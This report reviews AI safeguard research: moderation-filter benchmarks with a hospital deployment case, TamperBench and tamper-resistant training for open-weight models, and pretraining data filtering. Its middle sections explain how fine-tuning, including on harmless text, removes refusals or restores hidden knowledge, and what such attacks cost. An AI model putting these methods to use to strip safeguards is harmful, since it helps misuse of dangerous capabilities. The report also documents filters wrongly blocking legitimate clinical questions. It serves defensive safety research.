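*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general-purpose models used as filters, none of them the researchers' own. Its main moderation test used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and a second test used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured an older version of Llama Guard on different tests. NVIDIA also reproduces Meta's own results for Llama Guard 4.

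| Filter | Test | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Waibl and colleagues, prompts | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Waibl and colleagues, replies | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Waibl and colleagues, prompts | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Waibl and colleagues, replies | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's test, English replies | 69% | 11% |
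| Llama Guard 3 8B | *Safety-Flag* | 65.5% | 4.8% |

Llama Guard 4's false-alarm rate is four times as high in Meta's test as in the independent one, probably because Meta's examples were harder. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, which real traffic includes. The model gpt-oss-safeguard raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 300 harmless items, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs up to 1.3%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 harmless messages a day would see 130 false alarms.

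Neither filter is the best available. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open-weight classifier from Alibaba, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts without flagging any harmless ones, and took 0.19 seconds per prompt, compared with about half a second for gpt-oss-safeguard. Google's small ShieldGemma-2B caught only 18.3%, so an operator that chooses a filter because its name is well known could end up with a poor one.

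The table also covers only plainly worded requests. Waibl and colleagues tested disguised requests separately but did not include Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. In that test, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b model, used as a filter, caught 88.2% of the disguised harmful requests and flagged 14.7% of harmless requests written in the same styles.

OpenAI's figures suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard has difficulty applying several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right for that piece of content. The larger version was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that reasoning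 about every message takes a lot of time and computing. The company uses smaller classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model examines.

### A hospital that runs its own model

A hospital might run an open-weight model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. Doctors and nurses would use it through a web page on the hospital's network. The hospital would want to stop a disgruntled employee, or an intruder with a stolen password, from getting help with a covert poisoning.

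A hospital may need a filter more than it realises, because the medical models it would naturally be drawn to can be much less safe than the general models they are built on. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to a range of models. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while a version fine-tuned for medicine gave unsafe answers to 61.2%.

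In the same study, a small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 1,085 of the 1,100 questions. With that filter in front of it, the medical model could have given at most 15 unsafe answers.

But the filter also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. One blocked question asked which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients, and another how to prevent dangerous sedation in intensive care. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) explains that ordinary clinical vocabulary overlaps heavily with the vocabulary of harm.

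Suppose the staff send 5,000 messages a day, five of them malicious. The next table applies the rates Li and colleagues measured for three filters.

| Filter | Malicious messages caught, out of 5 | Harmless messages blocked, out of 4,995 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 4.9 | 370 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | about 4.9 | 190 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 2.3 | 10 |

With Llama Guard, only about one alert in 75 would be genuine. Staff would soon ignore the alerts or take their questions to a chatbot on their phones, where the hospital has no filter or logs. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, since the harmless test questions came from medical licensing exams, while many hospital messages are about discharge letters and appointments. The hospital would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

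OpenAI's filter looks much less disruptive, although it misses more than half of the malicious messages. It also runs on OpenAI's machines, so using it would send staff messages outside the hospital, which chose to self-host to avoid that.

It might be better for Llama Guard or Granite Guardian to screen every message and pass the suspicious ones to gpt-oss-safeguard, which the hospital can run locally. The hospital's policy could allow questions about lethal doses when the aim is to avoid or treat an overdose, and forbid questions about hiding a poisoning. If this second check cleared nine in ten of Llama Guard's false alarms, 37 a day would remain, few enough for a pharmacist to review. It would also clear some malicious messages, and a well-informed employee could describe a poisoning as a treatment problem. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model needs an H100 processor, while the smaller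 one is faster and needs less computing power.

The hospital must also decide what to do after an alert. When Li and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe and helpful answers fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The model had usually refused the dangerous part and offered safe guidance, such as where to get help, whereas the filter blocked the question. If a model already refuses well, the hospital might do better to let the reply through and record the alert for review, but the fine-tuned medical model would need the block.

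## TamperBench: whether refusal training can be made hard to remove

A filter only works if the person running the model keeps it on, and a hostile user won't. Against such users, the developer has to rely on safeguards in the weights, usually refusal training. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusal training survive further training, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a standard set of tests, to find out whether any of them work.

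### Why refusals are easy to undo

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact, so a person who wants answers the model refuses to give only needs to make it likely to answer again. That takes a much smaller change to the weights than teaching it chemistry would.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examines a harmless skill, writing stories with a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned a language model that had this skill until it almost never produced a twist. The model's activations still held the information needed to recognise such stories, especially after gentler fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the skill back in, the model needed far fewer examples than a control model.

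*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why safety training is shallow. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a model that gets past the opening can still produce the rest of a harmful answer. It also depends on a small share of the weights. Because the original training used vastly more data than the safety training, further fine-tuning tends to move the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

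Fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can make a model comply with harmful requests, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The altered model usually remains useful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) examined three altered versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune online. Two had noticeably lost general ability but still performed about as well as Llama-2-13b, a respectable open-weight model of the time.

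### Losing refusals by accident

The researchers fine-tuned one of those three versions on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers with no harmful examples. The answers in such a collection always do what the user asks, so training on them strengthens the model's tendency to comply without reinforcing its tendency to refuse. Something similar probably made the medical version of Llama 3.1 8B so much less safe than the original.

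Some harmless datasets damage a model's safety more than others. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites research linking the damage to particular features of the text and to how closely the new examples resemble those used in safety training. A company can't easily see either by reading its data, so it has to test the finished model.

Hossain and colleagues measured accidental loss of refusal training by fine-tuning models on 1,350 passages from ordinary books. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies averaged 0.35 afterwards, compared with 0.85 after deliberate tampering. A typical company would probably see a score below 0.35, because Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model, whereas a company would choose the settings that best suited its task.

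### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards survive an attacker's changes to its weights. The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, which need not be robust. The program then copies the model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. It measures how well the safeguard works on the copy, then adjusts the original weights to make the safeguard more resistant to that attack. A second adjustment preserves the model's ordinary ability. The program repeats this cycle 750 times with different simulated attacks.

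In mathematical form, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first part measures safety after an attack. The function attack(θ) takes the starting weights θ and returns the weights after the simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low when the safeguard still works on those weights, and D_TR is the set of examples used to check this. E is the average over A_train, the set of attacks used in training.

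The second part, L_retain, covers ordinary ability and is low when the model still performs well on D_retain, a collection of harmless text. The multipliers λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each part counts. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_TR to 3 or 4 and λ_retain to 1. Without the second part, the program could score very well by filling the model with random noise, since nobody can recover dangerous abilities from a model that can't do anything.

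L_retain itself adds two quantities, averaged over the harmless texts x:

L_retain = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ]

L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the next word. The other term measures how far the model's internal states h have moved from those produced by θ₀, the weights before tamper-resistant training began.

Finding the best adjustment exactly would require tracing how every starting weight affects the outcome of the whole attack, which may not be feasible. TAR approximates this adjustment by calculating what change to the attacked weights would improve the safeguard, then making the same change to the original weights.

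The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximise the attacker's training error, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this hindered only the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the error fell quickly. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, and this eventually held through all 64 steps. For refusals, they used a loss that falls as the model more strongly prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

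They tested dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. The next table gives their results, averaged over 26 kinds of fine-tuning for biosecurity and 24 for the other subjects.

| Subject | Score of the original model | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering | General knowledge, original model | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
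| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On biosecurity, models protected by every rival method scored above 60% again after tampering, so TAR looked like a large advance. But it lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept in a product that has to compete for users.

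The results for refusals were much weaker. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the model trained with TAR and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Models meant to break when misused

An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and remains capable. TAR is meant to preserve the model's refusals. Researchers have also tried to make models lose their capabilities if an attacker removes those refusals.

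The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), which aimed to make a model hard to adapt to a harmful task but easy to adapt to a useful one. In its experiment, the harmful task was identifying people's gender. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings, but the protected model learned the task about as poorly as a model that started from random weights. It still learned the permitted task well, although the developers' training had included practice on that task.

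This early version took away the attacker's head start without damaging anything else. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) argues that it stayed vulnerable to more intensive fine-tuning because nothing tied the model's harmful ability to its ordinary ones. The paper's method, SEAM, ties them together using gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to change the weights during training to reduce the model's error. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradient for harmful answers points the opposite way from the gradient for ordinary tasks. Each step towards better harmful answers should then make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

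*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes two other self-destructing methods. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on an unrelated, harmless subject. An attacker who trains this behaviour away is supposed to also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

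### How TamperBench tests a model

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened, including one with TAR.

TamperBench subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering. Six were forms of fine-tuning on harmful examples, two were fine-tuning on harmless text, and one altered the model's internal states while it was running. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, a search program ran 40 trials with different training settings to find the most harmful result, for a total of 6,720 trials. The attack on internal states used a single configuration because each run took seven or eight times as much computation.

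A judging model scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the tested model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers discarded every trial in which the tested model lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that had scored 40%, for example, still had to score at least 36%.

This limit excludes results that overstate the danger. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B was one whose score on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%. That model would comply with almost anything but would probably get the details wrong. The limit also treats self-destructing methods fairly, because they count as successful if they force the attacker to wreck the model.

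All 21 models had a worst case above 0.74. Among unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst cases ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The attacker's choice of method made little difference. The most effective kind of fine-tuning averaged 0.84 across the models, and plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82.

The smallest models scored somewhat lower. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under deliberate tampering, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The two refused about equally often, and the gap arose because the smaller model was worse at writing detailed answers. The developer's later training had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with, but instruction-tuned Llama models gave better harmful answers once tampering had removed their refusals.

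After tampering, the unhardened model refused 10% of the time, and four of the five hardened models refused about as rarely. One of these four, trained with CRL, held up better against harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with the unhardened model's 0.35 (lower is better). That could help a company that fine-tunes carelessly.

TAR was the exception. It still refused 38% of the time, and its worst case was 0.12 lower than the unhardened model's 0.88. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the unhardened model and about 10% for guessing. Some of the loss came from wrongly formatted answers, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 24%.

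The harmfulness scores depend somewhat on which model judges them. When Hossain and colleagues used a different judge, most scores fell, and TAR averaged 0.41 across deliberate tampering, compared with 0.76 for the unhardened model. So 0.74 is not a fixed level of danger, and TAR's advantage may be bigger than in the main results. TAR does large damage to the model under either judge.

Larger models were not obviously more resistant to tampering. In a smaller experiment with 30 trials per pairing and 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. Under the same kind of tampering, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Under a second kind, the two Qwen models had almost the same score.

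### Seven defences on three models

The hardened models came from different laboratories using different data and settings. For a more even comparison, Hossain and colleagues wrote their own versions of seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used the settings recommended in the original papers and repeated the full search for attacks. The next table gives scores averaged over the deliberate kinds of tampering.

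| Defence | What it does during training | Result after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Reduces how much a simulated harmful step would help an attacker | Within 0.04 of the unprotected model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CRL | Groups the internal states for harmful prompts together, so the model cannot answer them in detail | Within 0.04 on the same two models |
| RSN-Tune | Trains only the neurons that respond to harmful prompts | Within 0.04 on the same two models |
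| SDD | Teaches unrelated answers to harmful prompts, so that removing them should damage the model | Within 0.04 on the same two models |
| CTRL | Rewrites training answers into more predictable text | Still 0.70 or more, and general ability on the Llama models fell from about 40% to 8% |
| T-Vaccine | Practises refusals while disturbing selected layers of the model | Still 0.70 or more, with a similar loss of ability |
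| TAR | Practises against simulated attacks | From 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and no effect on the other two |

The testers may be partly responsible for some of these failures. CTRL's damage also appeared when they fine-tuned the models on the same data without the CTRL method, so the data or settings may be to blame. They could not get RSN-Tune to work even with its inventors' code. T-Vaccine's inventors had measured the model's ability only after users fine-tuned it for a task, and may never have intended the model to work well before that.

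Hossain and colleagues therefore gave two defences, Booster and TAR, an easier test. They limited the attacker to 64 steps, made only 2% of the training examples harmful, and also searched for the best settings for each defence. In this test, Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR cut that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every model still had a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher with either defence.

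The easier test resembles the situation of a company that fine-tunes on customer messages and has failed to remove a few harmful ones. Booster might protect that company quite well, though the model would lose some general ability. It would not stop someone who had collected harmful examples on purpose. Hossain said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model will stay safe no matter who modifies it. He urged governments to assess models more rigorously before buying them for public services.

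### How thousands of steps became several hundred

The papers that introduced these defences had often reported far better results. Casper and colleagues note that papers on new defences often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. The TAR paper now claims resistance to hundreds of steps, down from up to 5,000 in an earlier version.

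Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found out why such claims weaken. They retested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal states for harmful text towards random noise. They used the inventors' published models and only the kinds of attack that the inventors said their defences could withstand.

The simplest change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the training examples and run each attack five times. The original code always presented the examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. The original TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third recovered only part of the biosecurity knowledge. In the repeated tests, the best run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to that of the original model. The published results were within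 the range of the new ones, but at the end most favourable to TAR.

An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so an average over many runs understates the risk. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, each extra run gives the attacker another chance to succeed, and a defence that holds in 80% of runs has only a 33% chance of holding five times in a row.

TAR had another weakness, which its reported average barely reflected. Tamirisa and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both found that a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute largely broke the defence. Only two of the 28 simulated attackers in the average used it. Twenty of the 28 used the same training data with different settings.

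Qi and colleagues also found that standard training software broke both defences more reliably than the inventors' custom programs did. TAR seemed to work largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which ruined some attacks, but the knowledge came back when training stayed stable.

The test format also affected the scores. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity test, roughly what guessing would produce. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45%. A second version of TAR fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

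The most telling test used only harmless text. Fine-tuning TAR on text it was meant to remember restored much of its biosecurity knowledge, and fine-tuning RepNoise on a hundred harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions. The harmless text could not have taught either model the information it was supposed to have forgotten, so that information must still have been in the weights.

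Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences hold up against an attacker who uses no special technique and just keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences to each of four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the set three times. They repeated this with three settings for the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, for a total of 72 runs. Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale that TamperBench uses. On Llama-3.1-8B with the largest adjustments, the defended models' final scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

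That tally counts any increase in harmfulness as erosion, so it includes some defences that did fairly well. One called VAA kept harmfulness low throughout on the model Zephyr-7B. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, which is how a self-destructing defence is meant to work. Still, Zloczower and colleagues identify a problem that better engineering may not solve. The developer must finalise the defence before release, and the attacker can then inspect it and decide how long to train, so a defence trained against 64-step attacks may fail against one of 65 steps.

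The obvious response is to practise against longer attacks. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, which does this cheaply by simulating one long attack and reusing the result for many rounds of defensive training. It minimises

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

Here δ is the change the simulated attack made to the weights, L is the model's error on safe replies, and α sets how much the attacked version counts relative to the unaltered one.

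The paper reports that, compared with the next best method, PATCHER cut successful attacks by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three sets of harmful requests. All three figures come from attacks using one collection of harmful training examples. With another collection, the success rate on the first set of requests fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Across all combinations, attacks on PATCHER succeeded between 15.7% and 71.4% of the time, while attacks on TAR succeeded between 72.1% and 97% of the time. PATCHER is probably a real improvement, but its inventors ran these tests themselves, mainly on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and TAR also looked strong at this stage.

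*TamperTest*, a testing program presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, records a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. This should make it easier to spot defences that fail just after the point where their inventors stopped testing. Models are also vulnerable to tampering that is cheaper than fine-tuning and needs no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, from the ICML conference in 2026, reports that three models, one with a self-destructing safeguard, gave substantially more harmful replies under such tampering.

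### What it costs to break a safeguard

Defenders of tamper-resistant training reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Qi and colleagues, whose work did much to undercut the claims made for these methods, accept that they may make tampering harder for some attackers. They compare the methods to safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so buyers can decide whether that is long enough for a guard to arrive.

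For open-weight models, those 15 minutes cost little. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a model with about 7 billion weights cost roughly $200, or two cents a step. At that rate, 500 steps would cost $10. An attacker who copied TamperBench's approach by running 40 trials of 1,000 steps each would spend about $800. A model ten times as large might cost ten times as much, which a determined individual could still afford.

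Computing also gets cheaper. By the essay's estimate, for an attack to still cost more than $10,000 in three years, the safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to break today if only hardware improves, at about 1.4 times a year. If training methods keep improving too, the combined rate is about 4.2 times a year, and the safeguard would have to cost more than $700,000 to break today. The second estimate is very uncertain because training methods improve in jumps. Even the lower one is more than a hundred times the $200 that the essay gives for the most resistant method it identifies, which filters the training data instead of relying on refusals.

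The cost of training a similar model from scratch also limits how much protection any safeguard can add. Once removing the safeguard costs more than that, an attacker will train a model instead, and the cost of training falls every year.

Some people could afford $800 but wouldn't know how to run the trials or where to find suitable examples. According to the essay, this barrier should weaken as AI agents take over more of the engineering. The essay also notes that anyone able to pay for a laboratory to make biological weapons is unlikely to give up over a $10,000 computing bill.

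The strongest reason to doubt the argument for making refusal training harder to remove is that one attacker can do the work and share the altered checkpoint. The extra difficulty therefore helps most before the first capable person makes the effort, and the essay suggests using that time to prepare other defences.

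## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, which is why the tampering in TamperBench brought back harmful answers so easily. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out of the weights by leaving it out of the training data. If a model was never trained on text explaining how a virus became more contagious, removing its refusals will make it answer questions about the subject, but incorrectly. To get correct answers, an attacker would first have to train it on the subject.

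O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on the same text without most of the documents about biological threats.

Public experiments of this kind are rare. Stella Biderman, who had the idea for the project, explained in Fortune (2025) that most academic and non-profit groups cannot afford them, while the companies that can are very secretive about their training data.

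### Screening the documents

The training data contained hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues therefore screened every document with a filter that used very little compute, then ran a more careful check on the documents it flagged.

For the check that needed little compute, Deep Ignorance used a language model to list technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing, drawn from scientific papers related to biological threats. A program then searched every document for these terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training data without review by an AI model.

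A document with two blocked terms may still be harmless, since public health advice also mentions pathogens. A small classifier estimated how likely each such document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Its training examples included papers that experts had sorted into threat-related and general biology. Because the same knowledge appears on the web in other forms, the researchers also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles.

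The program removed any document that scored above a threshold, and the choice of threshold mattered a lot. The threshold was usually about 0.01, so even a low score led to removal. At 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the documents from the main stage of training.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more instructional and specialist material. They concentrated on two filters:

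- The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two blocked terms. This took out 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one.
- The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Documents that the classifier had cleared took their place, so the model still read plenty of science.

The filtered models repeated a little of their text so that every model trained on the same amount. The most compute-intensive arrangement, which used the classifier in both stages, added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. The weak filter added 0.61%.

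These figures don't account for filters that fail. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover the failure only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the choices from the model and calculated which answer it assigned the highest probability.

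| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

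Random guessing would score about 25% on the biothreat questions, so the strongly filtered model showed essentially no detectable knowledge when the answer choices were hidden. It scored higher when the choices were shown, perhaps because they still contained some clues. Its general scores barely changed, unlike those of the models trained with TAR.

The models were weak even without filtering. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original biothreat questions, and they never trained any of the models to hold a conversation. A model capable enough to be worth misusing will have been trained on far more text, and the experiment can't show how much of a filtered-out subject such a model could infer from the rest of that text.

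### Ten thousand steps of harmful training

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about biological threats for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted this better than any alternative in the experiment. Earlier defences had generally failed within several hundred steps.

The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal states become scrambled when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no dangerous biology in it quickly made it ineffective. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores. Unlike the models trained with circuit breaking or TAR, the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to restore.

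Running 10,000 steps costs little, at the roughly $200 estimated earlier, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think that finding the right texts may be harder. The collection they used is a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material, but it and its test questions belong to a set that cost more than $200,000 to produce. Somebody assembling the dangerous material would need expert help, which is presumably what the attacker wanted from the model. Still, as with an altered checkpoint, one person could do the work and share the result.

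The researchers also tried, without success, to strengthen the filter by adding false information about biological threats to the training data. Fine-tuning filtered models on the invented documents often raised their biothreat scores, possibly because the documents familiarised them with the subject's vocabulary and helped them guess.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did poorly without the abstract but well with it. A search tool can have the same effect by supplying the missing text. The developer cannot remove a model's ability to use text in its prompt without making the model useless for everything else.

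The researchers note that a person with a search tool could read the page themselves, in which case the model adds little. Their test can't show how much the model adds, because they chose questions that a layperson could easily answer given the abstract. A novice with twenty papers and a failed experiment would need much more help. A strong model might be able to compare the papers and suggest what went wrong, so this gap in the defence probably matters more as models improve.

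Circuit breaking partly closes the gap. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. They were also harder to manipulate through example questions and answers in the prompt or changes to their internal states. The two defences complement each other because filtering withstands fine-tuning, while circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of facts supplied in the prompt.

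However, no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it first and then supplied the abstract. Fine-tuning gradually removes the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies knowledge that filtering kept out of training. Combining the two defences is more useful to a company that runs the model on its own server, where users can supply documents but cannot change the weights.

The same weakness can be useful when the model runs on a server. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

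### Where filtering did less

Anthropic reported a more modest success the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut accuracy above chance by about a third. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss.

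Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier does not always make a good filter. Of the six methods they compared, a large model working from written instructions was the most accurate on sample documents. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. The samples were AI-written, and real web pages probably look different. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

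OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was more discouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused a filter from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same cut to its training data. After further training removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

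Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering, but it is a weak test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*. Halving the number of documents on a subject may remove few facts, because important facts appear in many documents. The two models also differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues suggest the result may be reassuring, because if twice as much biology text made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by adding more.

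In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also found weaknesses in the filtering of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Its developers had left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. When the fine-tuning data included close relatives of an excluded virus, less than an hour of computing on one chip in some cases brought the model's predictions for that virus close to its usual standard. With more distant relatives, much longer training helped only a little or not at all.

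Some of the excluded knowledge could be recovered without fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2's internal states already contained signals about the effects of viral mutations, though the model had never trained on those viruses. Species share biological machinery, so a model can learn about excluded organisms from permitted ones. Filtering its training data therefore requires leaving out more than the listed organisms. Predicting a sequence is much easier than producing a working virus, however, and even the fine-tuned model's mutation predictions correlated only weakly with laboratory measurements.

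### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that judges whole documents must either keep or discard a long article on farming that contains a hazardous paragraph on disease. Keeping the article lets the model learn from that paragraph, while discarding it also removes the harmless material on farming. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

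In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to mark individual tokens related to a forbidden subject. During training, they either hid those tokens from the model or let it see them without learning to predict them. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters.

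With the forbidden tokens hidden, that model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models.

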